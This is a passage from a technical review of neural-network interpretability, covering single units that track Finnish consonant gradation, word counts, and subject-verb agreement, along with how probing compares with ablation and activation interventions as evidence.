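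Spelling alone does not determine which words change. *Maito* becomes *maidon*, but *auto* keeps its *t*. Single consonants generally change only in old native words, whereas double consonants also change in recent loans such as *rokki* ("rock music"), whose genitive is *rokin*. A network can apply a rule to double consonants but must learn much of the single-consonant pattern word by word.

### Ten networks and a held-out test

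The LSTM encoder-decoders with attention processed words letter by letter. The bidirectional encoder produced 500 activations for each letter, or 250 for each reading direction if the two halves were equal. *Kukka* ("flower") becomes *kukan*, but *kukkaro* ("purse") becomes *kukkaron*, which keeps the *kk*. In a one-layer encoder, only a backward unit can distinguish the two words at the second *k*, because they differ only in later letters.

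Silfverberg and colleagues trained ten of these networks, which differed only in their random seeds, and reached about 95% accuracy. In each network, they compared every unit's mean activation where gradation occurs and where it does not. They used half of the data to pick five units and the other half to test the difference.

Testing the selected units on new words matters because the search covers 500 units. If none of them had anything to do with gradation, about 25 would still show a significant difference by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and the best five would be among those. Each of the five would have only a 5% chance of passing again on new words, and a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing three independent tests, one each for *p*, *t* and *k*.

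The two halves may not be fully independent, though. Finnish has many nouns in *-ointi*, such as *koordinointi* ("coordination"), whose genitives all change *nt* to *nn*. If some of them fall in each half, a unit that responds only to this ending could pass the test for *t*. It would be unlikely to pass for *p* and *k*, which is a good reason to test the three consonants separately.

The earlier studies had no comparable safeguard for their named units. Comparing means is also simpler than the classifier of Dalvi and colleagues. It tests each unit separately, so two nearly identical units both rank high and no penalty terms affect the result. But it misses information that only a combination of units carries. With enough words, even a very small difference between two means is statistically significant, so a unit can pass the test without being a reliable detector.

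### One unit for both directions

Eight of the ten networks had at least one unit that was active for gradation of *p*, *t* and *k* alike. This is fairly strong evidence that the networks did not memorize each of the 17 changes entirely separately. If each change had its own units, there would be no reason for the same unit to respond to all three consonants, let alone in eight separately trained networks.

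The most interesting example is unit 487 in model 3. Its activation is positive where a consonant weakens, as in *kiukku*, and negative where one strengthens, as in *liike*. If the unit only detected the letter *k*, its activation would have the same sign in both words. Detecting double consonants could explain the different signs, but not a positive activation at the single *k* of *aika*.

Another possible explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that unit 487 might respond to the word's ending and not to the direction of the change. Most nouns that strengthen end in *-e*, like *liike*, or in a consonant, while most that weaken end in another vowel. If the encoder's output lists the forward units first, as is customary, unit 487 belongs to the backward half and has already processed the ending when it reaches the consonant. The word *nukke* ("doll") could help separate the two explanations,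 since it ends in *-e* but weakens to *nuken*. A positive activation at its *kk* would favour the label that Silfverberg and colleagues gave the unit.

Unit 487 also makes mistakes. In *basilika* ("basil"), it is active as if the *k* were about to weaken, but the correct genitive, *basilikan*, keeps the *k*. This error is understandable, because the *k* of *aika* also stands between *i* and *a* and does disappear. The network still produced the correct form of *basilika*, so the decoder must have had other information that outweighed this unit, perhaps from units that encode the particular word.

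This case only partly meets Harding's condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent. The unit's activation was wrong, but the error did not appear in the output, so unit 487 probably does not determine gradation by itself. It could still be one of several units that make weakening more likely.

### Multiplying activations by factors down to −25

To test whether the units affect the output, Silfverberg and colleagues multiplied the units' activations by factors ranging from 1, which changes nothing, down to −25. A factor of 0 sets an activation to 0, which is the same as ablation. A factor of −1 changes an activation of 0.6 to −0.6, and a factor of −25 changes it to −15.

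Multiplying a unit's activation keeps its pattern across the letters of a word and exaggerates or reverses it, whereas setting the unit to a fixed value, as Bau and colleagues did, removes the pattern. If unit 487 controls the direction of gradation, reversing its sign should weaken consonants that ought to strengthen, so that *liike* might become *liiken* instead of *liikkeen*. It should also suppress ordinary weakening and produce *kiukkun* instead of *kiukun*. Silfverberg and colleagues report that this scaling can control both whether gradation occurs and its direction.

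The effect varied enormously between networks:

| Network | Outputs that lost gradation |
|---|---|
| Model 9 | Over half |
| Model 7 | About 7% |
| Model 8 | Almost none |

Although the three networks had the same design and training data, a researcher who trained only model 9 could have reported that a handful of units control Finnish gradation, and one who trained only model 8 that such units have no effect. Repeating the experiment with ten seeds is perhaps the most valuable part of the design. Bau and colleagues gave success rates for controlling tense in only one language pair.

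The larger factors push activations far outside their natural range of −1 to 1. A factor of −25 takes any activation larger than 0.04 in size out of this range. Current methods for language models often use much milder changes. *CANS* (2026) describes a way to steer these models by scaling neurons, with factors for safety and toxicity that differ from 1 by at most 0.75. In one of its experiments, scaling 8,000 neurons by 1.5 changed the models' behaviour on safety. The comparison is loose, because scaling thousands of neurons slightly can have as large a combined effect as scaling a few drastically. But if a unit's activation has to reach −15 before the output changes, the unit may have little influence at its normal values.

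Model 8's outputs hardly changed when its units were scaled by the same range of factors, so an extreme activation does not always destroy gradation. The decoder may give the scaled units little weight, or other units may hold enough of the same information.

### The network without a consistent unit

Model 9 lost the most gradation under scaling, yet it had no unit that passed the significance test for every type. From the test results alone, one would have expected scaling to have a smaller effect in this model than in the others.

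Such a mismatch is possible because the two measurements depend on different things. The significance test depends on how a unit's activation differs between words. The effect of scaling also depends on how strongly the decoder responds to the unit. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers, in which a unit's contribution to the output is its activation multiplied by one weight:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
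|---|---|---|
| Mean activation with gradation | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Mean activation without gradation | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Weight in the decoder | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Contribution at factor 1 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Contribution at factor −25 | −2.0 | −11.25 |

Unit A separates the two kinds of words far better, but scaling unit B changes the output more than five times as much. A search for differences in activation would rank A first.

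The units in model 9 might also respond to different consonants, one to *k* and another to *t*. Scaling them together could then remove gradation from all the words, even though no single unit handles every type. Scaling the units one at a time and counting how many words lose gradation for each consonant would show whether this is what happened.

Model 9 is evidence that a few units can strongly influence gradation, but it is weak evidence for a general gradation unit. In model 3, by contrast, the activations of unit 487 fit an abstract description well, but the unit's error on *basilika* did not affect the output.

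### What the random units control for

Silfverberg and colleagues also scaled randomly chosen units to test whether the loss of gradation depended on the selected units, since multiplying any activation by −25 might confuse the decoder. Bau and colleagues did not include such a control in their erasure test.

The result of a random control can depend on which units it includes. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026), which also sets single units to zero or scales them, therefore averages its controls over five random seeds.

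Even if setting selected units to zero has a clearly larger effect than doing the same to random units, the selected units may not carry information about the specific input. Yavuz (2026) showed this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* with a small language model that had to choose the correct capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other questions also had almost no effect, because these neurons had nearly the same activations for every question. The model depended on that constant signal, but there was no evidence that the neurons carried information about the particular capital.

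The Finnish units can't be constant, because the search selected them for a difference between words with and without gradation. That difference could still be small compared with the part of the activation that is the same for both. If a unit averages 0.6 with gradation and 0.5 without it, multiplying by −25 turns these values into −15 and −12.5. Both shift by at least 13, although they originally differed by only 0.1. The scaling would then mostly change the part of the activation that is unrelated to gradation.

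Swapping activations between words would avoid this. One could copy a unit's activation at the *t* of *auto*, which does not change, to the *t* of *maito*, which does. If the network then produced *maiton* instead of *maidon*, a value the unit normally takes would have prevented the change from *t* to *d*. The same swap with random units would be the control.

The number of units required also needs testing. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions and tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. One question asked for a fact about the main character of *The Lion King*, and the correct answer was "Scar". Copying the neurons' activations from a question about the main character alone usually made the three models prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba". When the whole group had this effect, a subset of one to eight neurons was enough to produce it. Five units in a Finnish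 network have only 32 subsets, so the same analysis would be easy.

### When the same unit does return

Networks trained from different seeds sometimes vary less than the Finnish ones. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM encoder-decoder without attention to repeat English words from their phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. The encoder and decoder each had 128 units, and the model learned to repeat all 30,000 training words. The researchers then set one unit at a time to zero.

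Most of these ablations produced errors on fewer than 20% of the test words, but setting unit 49 to zero raised the error rate to as much as 80%. The network usually stopped too early, for instance repeating "framework" without the final *k* and "fishing" as "fish". Dager and colleagues then retrained the network from ten other seeds. In each network, only two to four units caused errors on more than 20% of the test words when ablated, and ablating the most important one always made words end too early.

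The difference in design may explain part of the contrast with Finnish gradation. Without attention, everything the decoder receives about the word passes through the encoder's final state, so the network has fewer alternatives if one unit fails. Dager and colleagues also chose the smallest network that learned the training words perfectly, which leaves less room for redundancy. Training also rewards a signal for word length on every example, because every word has an end, whereas only some Finnish nouns undergo gradation.

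A network can have an indispensable unit and still spread other information across many units. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied the same word-repetition network. They measured how each phoneme changed the encoder's whole state, which is the hidden and cell states joined into 256 numbers. The direction of the change depended on the phoneme and rotated gradually with its position in the word. The size of the change decreased at later positions.

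They tested this description by editing the state. To turn "ant" into "ast", for example, they added a vector that should replace the *n* in second position with an *s*, then checked whether the decoder produced "ast". An edit that included the rotation worked better than one that changed only the size. In this account, no single unit represents "*s* in second position", even though removing unit 49 alone makes the decoder get most words wrong.

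In Transformers, Nandan and colleagues found that the few neurons that recur across seeds also tend to be stable during training. More than 80% of the neurons they classed as universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. A similar look at earlier checkpoints of the Finnish networks could show whether a general gradation unit emerges early or only after the network has learned the separate changes.

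### From gradation units to sound directions

Research on inflection has since moved to Transformers. Astrach and Pinter (2025), in *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, trained Transformer encoder-decoders on phonetic spellings in seven languages and used probes to recover features such as whether a consonant is voiced. The probes failed when the labels were shuffled, so they were not just memorizing. Features involved in local changes, such as voicing in Turkish, were easy to recover from the vectors for individual phonemes. Turkish *kebap* becomes *kebabı* in the accusative, a consonant change much like gradation. Vowel harmony, which requires the vowels of a word to share a feature, was clearer in the encoder's output, where each vector can depend on the whole word.

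Astrach and Pinter plotted the vectors for one phoneme and found that they did not cluster across random seeds. The networks may still have learned the same facts about the phoneme, because two networks can arrange the same information along different axes. A unit's number therefore has no meaning outside its own network, and a search like that of Silfverberg and colleagues has to start again for every seed. Networks trained only to copy words did as well as the inflection networks on the phoneme probes, or better, so the features may be useful for processing words in general and not just for inflecting them.

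The closest successor to the Finnish experiment is *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026), which studies the English articles "a" and "an". Kim and Lee looked for a direction instead of a single unit. They trained a classifier on the vectors of ordinary words such as "banana" and "apple", whose spelling matches their sound, and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". In three language models, it correctly classified 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 exceptions. This held-out test is stricter than splitting the data into halves, because a classifier that had learned only spelling would fail it. Words such as *nukke* could serve as the exceptions in a similar Finnish test.

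After Kim and Lee removed this direction from the vectors, a new classifier did no better than chance on ordinary words. So the information lies along one direction, even though many entries of the vector may contribute to it. They then set the value along this direction to the average for the other article at the point where the model chooses the article, before the next word appears. This reversed the choice in up to 84–90% of cases, depending on the model. Unlike multiplying by −25, this intervention uses a value typical of ordinary text.

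The direction's role was narrower than its label might suggest. When Kim and Lee varied the direction in an invented word and asked the models whether the word began with a vowel sound, the answers changed only slightly and inconsistently.

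## Counting and agreement units in recurrent networks without attention

Unlike Lopyrev's headline generator, the translators and the Finnish inflection networks, the recurrent networks described next have no attention, so they must carry all the information needed later in their own state. Some are not encoder-decoder models either. These networks are useful for comparison because researchers have worked out, step by step, how some of their units count words or keep track of a distant subject.

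### A copier that counts letters

Neural translation models without attention produce output of about the right length, although no part of their design sets when the decoder stops. In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) investigated why, starting with a toy LSTM encoder-decoder that has four hidden units and copies strings of the letters a and b. After training it on 2,500 random strings of up to nine letters, they recorded each unit's cell state.

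Unit 1 tracks length. Its cell value falls by about 1 for each letter the encoder reads and rises by about 1 for each letter the decoder writes. When it is back at zero, the decoder outputs the end symbol. For "a b a b b b", which the encoder reads backwards, the values in round numbers are:

| Step | Encoder reads | Unit 1 | Decoder writes | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | −1 | a | −5 |
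| 2 | b | −2 | b | −4 |
| 3 | b | −3 | a | −3 |
| 4 | a | −4 | b | −2 |
| 5 | b | −5 | b | −1 |
| 6 | a | −6 | b | 0 |
| 7 | | | end symbol | |

The LSTM's update rule makes this kind of counting easy. If the forget and input gates are both close to 1 and the new content is close to −1, the cell value falls by almost 1 at each step. If the new content is close to +1, the cell value rises by almost 1 instead. The hidden state is bounded, so it can't hold such a count, but it can still signal the end. With an open output gate, it stays close to −1 until the count nears zero, then rises from −0.76 to 0 at the last letter, when the decoder needs this signal.

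The steps are not exactly 1, which matters on long strings. The copier turned a string of 28 b's into 27, and a small mismatch between the steps could cause this. If the value falls by 1 per letter read but rises by 1.04 per letter written, it is −28 + 27 × 1.04 = 0.08 after 27 letters are written. That is past zero, so the decoder stops one letter early. For a 14-letter string, the value after 13 letters is −0.48, so the decoder still writes the last one. This fits the results for strings of up to 14 letters, where the copier sometimes confused a and b but never got the length wrong.

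The missing b is good evidence that the decoder uses unit 1, because the unit's inaccuracy explains the error in the output. The Finnish gradation unit's mistake on *basilika*, by contrast, did not affect the word the network produced. However, Shi and colleagues did not set unit 1 to another value to see whether the copy became shorter.

The labels for the other units are less complete. Unit 2 records the number of b's minus the number of a's, plus 1 if the string ends in a. Unit 3 records how many a's the string begins with, and unit 4 has no simple description. These labels would give units 1 to 3 the same values for "a b a b b b", "a b b a b b" and "a b b b a b", because all three strings have the same length, the same surplus of b's and one a at the start. To copy them correctly, the network has to encode the order of the letters in finer differences that the labels leave out.

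### Length in a full translator

Shi and colleagues then trained an English-French translator with two layers of 1,000 units on 12 million sentence pairs. They recorded the encoder's cell values at 143,379 words and used linear regression to predict how many words the encoder had read. The table shows the results for the second layer. Its last column converts R-squared to a typical error, assuming the number of words read has a standard deviation of 10.

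| Units | R-squared | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 109 | 0.894 | 3.3 words |
| Units 109 and 334 | 0.936 | 2.5 words |
| Seven units chosen together | 0.955 | 2.1 words |
| All 1,000 units | 0.981 | 1.4 words |

No single unit counts as precisely as unit 1 does in the copier. The best units also carry overlapping information. In the first layer, the ten units with the highest individual scores together reached an R-squared of 0.868, while ten units chosen to complement one another reached 0.968.

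The evidence that the decoder uses these units is weaker for the translator than for the copier. Shi and colleagues plotted units 109 and 334 during the translation of one sentence but did not ablate either unit. The two behaved similarly but not identically. Shi and colleagues concluded that the units only contribute to the decision to stop, rather than acting as a simple switch. This makes sense, since the right length for a translation depends on the words the decoder has chosen. Units of this kind also develop in translators with attention, where Bau and colleagues found position units.

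Linear regression can predict a count with a very high R-squared even when the network does not represent the count along a single line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Linear regression predicted the count with an R-squared of 0.985, but the model's internal states for different counts lay along a twisting curve that took six dimensions to describe well. When the researchers replaced the state in those six dimensions with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction of where the line should break.

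The evidence that a unit counts is stronger if its activation also changes at the point where the task requires it. In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM with 100 units to recall the middle word of a 300-word sequence. Its two best counting units had R-squared values of 0.919 and 0.901. In the example they plotted, both activations rose steadily up to the middle word and then fell almost to zero. A unit that only drifted upwards over time would have kept rising after the middle word.

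### Four groups of units that place a word

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM, with one state vector instead of two. It has an update gate z and a reset gate r, both between 0 and 1:

```
new_t = tanh(W x_t + U (r_t * h_{t-1}) + b)
h_t   = z_t * h_{t-1} + (1 − z_t) * new_t
```

A GRU cannot keep adding 1 to a counter, because each new state is a weighted average of the old state and a tanh output, and so stays between −1 and 1. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) compared LSTMs and GRUs on strings such as a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. Single units in the LSTMs visibly counted, again slightly imprecisely. The GRUs did worse, and their activations were much harder to interpret.

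Lee, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing the Functionalities of Neurons for Gated Recurrent Unit Based Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, found out how a GRU encoder-decoder counts. They trained it to produce the next line of a book or song with a given word in a given position. For example, adding "moon" and "3" to the end of the input line requests "moon" as the third word. The model put the word in the right place about 98% of the time.

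Lee and colleagues searched for the responsible units in three stages. They first trained a linear classifier on the hidden states and kept the units it relied on most, much as Dalvi and colleagues did. They then estimated how much each unit contributed to the probability of the requested word and discarded those that contributed little. Finally, they replaced the remaining units' values and checked whether the output changed as expected. They found four groups, each with roughly 15% to 25% of the units. The first three results in the table are for lines from books.

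| Group | Behaviour | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | Hold the word's identity almost unchanged until one step before it is due | Set to zero one step before | Word in the right place only 20% of the time |
| Counting | Drop when the model reads the position number, further for later positions, then climb steadily | Replace with values from one to three steps earlier | Word appears that many steps late about 99% of the time |
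| Triggering | Change sharply one step before the word is due | Copy those values to an earlier step | Word appears early 90% to 94% of the time |
| Outputting | Give the word the highest score when it is due | Set to zero | Word almost never in the right place |

The GRU therefore compensates for its limited range by starting the count at different values. For a later position, the count starts lower and takes more steps to reach the top of the range. Near the top, the counting units activate the triggering units. Some counting units instead start high and fall.

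The triggering units work through the gates of the outputting and storing units. For the word to appear, the outputting units have to change quickly, which requires update gates near 0. The storing units have to influence the new content, which requires reset gates near 1. Lee and colleagues masked the triggering units for the word "i" and measured both sets of gates. The average update gate of the outputting units rose from 0.067 to 0.410, so these units would keep 41% of their old values instead of 7%. The average reset gate of the storing units fell from 0.860 to 0.594.

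The test of the counting units is the most convincing. Disturbing a fifth of the units at random might prevent the word from appearing, but it would be unlikely to delay it by exactly two steps. The replacement values also came from earlier steps of the same output, so they were values the units naturally take, unlike the extreme activations in the Finnish experiment.

However, these results are about large groups of units. Each word has its own four groups, the groups can overlap, and one unit may store the word at first and help output it later. A label such as "storing unit" therefore applies only to a particular word and stage. This may be why single GRU units looked so uninterpretable in the earlier comparison.

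Some Transformers solve a similar problem by attending to the target length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length. Three attention heads (separate attention mechanisms within a layer) used the requested length as the model wrote. One was most active early in the sentence, another became active around the middle, and the third peaked at the end.

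### Two units for a distant subject

In "the boys near the car greet", the verb has to agree with "boys", although "car" is closer. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studied how an LSTM that predicts the next word gets this agreement right. The network, which others had trained on Wikipedia text, has two layers of 650 units and no separate encoder and decoder. It gets a sentence right if it assigns a higher probability to the correct verb form than to the wrong one.

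Lakretz and colleagues set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the test on 600 sentences of each type. Only two units, both in the second layer, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences when set to zero. In the table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Example | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boy greets" | 100% | – | – |
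| "the boys greet" | 100% | – | – |
| "the boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| "the boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| "the boys near the cars greet" | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| "the boy near the cars kindly greets" | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| "the boys near the car kindly greet" | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones, so these effects are much more specific than a drop in BLEU. The results also depended on the test sentences. On a collection of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had little effect, so that collection alone would not have revealed the singular unit.

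The gates explain how the number survives the second noun. In an idealized version, the plural unit works like this:

| Word read | Input gate | Forget gate | Output gate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "boys" | 1 | 0 | | Clears the cell and stores "plural" |
| "near", "the" | 0 | 1 | | Keeps the stored value |
| "car" | 0 | 1 | 1 | Ignores "car" and passes on "plural" for the next word |

The real gates follow this pattern closely, except that the input gate does not fully close on the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compounds such as "the car doors", where the second noun determines the number. The weights from units 776 and 988 to the output layer also fit, since they separate singular from plural verb forms.

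### The unit that controls the gates

Something has to keep the gates in these positions until the verb arrives. Lakretz and colleagues predicted how many phrases are still open at each word by regression on all the hidden units, then picked out the units with unusually large weights. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to its verb, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes in between, and its activity drops immediately afterwards.

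Unit 1150 has exceptionally high weights to the forget gates of both number units and exceptionally negative weights to their input gates. While it is active, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored number. After the verb, its activation becomes negative and has the opposite effect, so the number units can store the number of a new subject.

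Unit 1150 probably shares this function with other units. Ablating all the units with unusually large weights together lowered accuracy significantly more than ablating random sets of the same size in four of five tests with an intervening noun, and the difference narrowly missed significance in the fifth. But ablating unit 1150 alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, or the first search would have found it along with units 776 and 988.

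Averaging activations across units could easily hide such a unit. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, trained LSTM language models with 64 units and compared each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree with the units' mean activation. The correlations were weak, and those for the forget gates ranged from 0.152 in Latin to 0.335 in Norwegian, with English at 0.316. If only one of the 64 units tracked depth, it would barely affect the mean.

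Qian and colleagues correlated single units only with the length of the input so far. Some cell values tracked this length, but no hidden-state or gate value tracked it strongly, which is consistent with the copier's use of the cell state. They predicted a word's syntactic role, such as subject or object, from all 64 values at once, so their results include no single units comparable to Lopyrev's subject and object units. The input and forget gates gave the best predictions overall and the cell state the worst.

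They also coloured sentences by the activation of single units, as Karpathy and colleagues had done. One unit responded to determiners such as "a" even after they shuffled the sentence, so it probably responds to the word itself and not to its place in a phrase. Another responded to prepositions that introduce a phrase of their own, but not to "up" in "ratchet up tensions", where it belongs to the verb. The second unit is more interesting because the word alone does not show which use is meant, though a few coloured sentences are weak evidence.

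### Why agreement with a nearby subject is distributed

Removing unit 776 or 988 hardly affects agreement in "the boys greet" because other units also encode the subject's number for a short time. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer. They encode the number of the most recent noun, so in "the boys near the car" they switch from plural to singular at "car".

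A classifier was trained to recognize the subject's number from the network's activity at the subject, excluding the long-range units 776 and 988. It worked well on the next few words, but at the second noun its predictions became almost completely reversed. A classifier trained on either long-range unit remained accurate. Ablating the ten short-range units together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten units.

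When the verb closely follows its subject, any unit that records the latest noun's number is useful, and its gates need no special control. This may be why many units share that task and no single one is essential. Carrying the number past another noun requires gates that open and close at the right words, and the network developed only two units that do this reliably.

The two systems can also conflict. When the network chose the wrong verb form, the long-range units still almost always favoured the correct one. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units interfered, but did not test this.

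### A failure predicted from the mechanism

In a follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) examined 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random seeds. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb, ablating two of the 1,300 units reduced average accuracy to chance. These networks varied far less than the Finnish gradation networks. The most important unit showed the same gate pattern in 19 of the 20, although in some of them it encoded singular and plural with opposite signs instead of encoding only one of the two.

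If only one or two units can carry a noun's grammatical number past another noun, the network cannot store two different numbers at once. In "The son that the girls next to the father love avoids", it would have to store the singular of "son" until "avoids" and the plural of "girls" until "love". The units already store the number of "son" when "girls" appears, so the network should get the outer verb, "avoids", right and the inner verb, "love", wrong.

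The Italian network did so on sentences of this form. When the two subjects differed in number, it performed better than chance on the outer verb and worse than chance on the inner one. Italian speakers also made more errors on the inner verb but stayed above chance. Few findings about single units have led to a prediction this specific, and its success supports the mechanism more strongly than another ablation would have.

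A Transformer can do the same job with an attention head instead of a protected memory. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced agreement in the language model Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one head. Ten neurons process the number at the subject, the head carries it to the last word before the verb, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb form. Replacing the activations of this circuit with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with activations from a sentence whose subject had the other number moved the preference 83% of the way to the other form. Many more neurons were involved early in training.

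The ten subject neurons respond to plurals, while their activations at singular nouns resemble those at words that are not nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry in the smaller Pythia-70M. Among the features that an additional network extracted from the model's activations, the plural ones controlled the verb more effectively than the singular ones. The Italian LSTMs also fell back on the singular when their number units were removed. All these models seem to mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, whereas the English LSTM has a separate unit for each number.

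For the copier, the GRU and the agreement networks, researchers have identified the units that hold the information and described how it affects the output. The attention-based cases mostly lack such an account, though Lopyrev's unit 12 comes closest. Bau and colleagues did not trace how the decoder turns their tense unit's activation into a verb ending. Attention may also make dedicated memory units less necessary. A decoder that can look back at "boys" when it needs the verb does not have to keep the plural in memory past "car", so a translator with attention may never develop a counterpart to unit 776.

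## Whether the network uses what a unit responds to

Setting unit 776 to zero made the agreement network choose the wrong verb form after plural subjects, so the network almost certainly uses that unit. Most of the named units in the translation and headline models lack such evidence. Researchers showed, often with a probe, that these units vary with negation, months or parts of speech, but a probe can succeed on information that the rest of the network does not use. For example, at the start of a headline, Lopyrev's unit 9 still distinguished subjects from objects, but the decoder's value for it was usually 0, so the difference had no effect on attention.

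Training can leave information in a network that the task doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The networks encoded linguistic properties that this task did not require, and much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors used as input. In artificial tasks, probes recovered properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise in the training data.

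Removing the information is a better test, but it can also mislead. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes Transformers that process strings of brackets. A probe could estimate depth, the number of open brackets (correlation 0.67), but removing the direction that carried depth from the model's internal state did not lower accuracy on the harder test sets. Interventions inside the attention mechanism showed that the same direction helps determine where the model attends, so the removal result alone would have suggested that the model does not use depth when it does.

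### Judging a ranking by its own probe

Antverg and Belinkov identified two problems with ranking units by probe in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. The first arises when researchers evaluate a ranking with the same kind of probe that produced it. A high score may mean that the ranking found the right units, or that the probe does well with almost any units, as Dalvi and colleagues' retrained classifier did with the lowest-ranked tenth. (Listing each word's most frequent tag does well with no units at all.)

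To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov used two multilingual Transformers, M-BERT and XLM-R, which represent each word by 768 units per layer. They tested 13 grammatical properties, such as tense and gender, across nine languages and three layers. This gave 156 combinations of language, property and layer for each model. They compared three rankings:

- Linear is Dalvi and colleagues' method, slightly modified to sort the units by their average absolute weight.
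- Gaussian fits bell curves to the activations for each label. It then builds a list by repeatedly adding the unit that most improves the classifier.
- Probeless uses no classifier. It sorts the units by how much their mean activation differs between labels, much as the Finnish study did.

They tested each ranking, its reverse and a random order with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier. In almost half of the combinations, the top units of every ranking beat random units, which beat the bottom units. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of units. Each classifier sometimes did better with random or bottom-ranked units than the other did with its own top units.

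Some of the Gaussian classifier's success came from memorizing words, since it also learned random labels relatively well. It did badly when the activations did not follow bell curves, and sometimes scored lower than always guessing the most common label. With only a few units, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. The rankings still have some value, because each classifier usually did better with a ranking's top units than with randomly chosen ones.

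### Changing the units that the rankings chose

The second problem is that a probe measures what the units encode, which the model may not use. Antverg and Belinkov therefore changed the highest-ranked units and examined the models' word predictions in English, Spanish and French.

Setting units to zero showed little about whether the network uses what they respond to. In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2 caused no additional errors, whichever ranking was used to choose them. When errors did appear, the model mostly produced common words such as "and", and later punctuation. The words were not hidden from the model, so it only had to reproduce a word it had already received, which may explain why it could lose so many units.

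Shifting the activations towards another label worked much better:

```
new activation = old activation
                 + α × (mean for the new label − mean for the old label)
```

The factor α was 8 for the highest-ranked unit and fell towards 0 further down the list. An intervention succeeded if the model produced another form of the same word with a different value for the property. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counted, but changing it to "prepared" did not. Shifting the top 50 Probeless units for Spanish gender in layer 2 changed 37% of the predictions in this way, and 49% were wrong in total. Zeroing the same 50 units produced no successful changes and only 1% errors.

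The table gives success rates for M-BERT, with the number of shifted units beyond which the rate stopped rising appreciably.

| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60 units) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number, layer 12 | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

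Probeless usually came last in the probing tests but had the highest success rate in most of the interventions on M-BERT. The Gaussian ranking was the best at probing with few units but the worst in these interventions. In XLM-R, Linear and Probeless did about equally well. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

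The comparison favours Probeless, however. The intervention shifts each unit in proportion to the difference between its mean activations, and Probeless ranks units by that same difference. The units Probeless ranks highest therefore receive the largest shifts, and would probably have the largest effect even if the model used all its units equally. A factor of 8 can also push activations far outside their usual range, as in the Finnish scaling experiment.

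Both models are Transformers, so the results do not show how often probes mislead in LSTM translators. The Finnish networks suggest that LSTMs have this problem too, because model 9 lost the most gradation under scaling but had no unit that passed the test for every consonant.

### Selective units in image classifiers

Research on image networks raised the same question about units that respond mainly to one class of image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit is:

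```
selectivity = (mean for its strongest class − mean for all other classes)
              / (mean for its strongest class + mean for all other classes)
```

A unit that averages 0.9 on pictures of cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Morcos and colleagues set units to zero in three image classifiers and measured how the resulting increase in loss correlated with the units' selectivity. In a small network that recognized handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. In a large network trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others.

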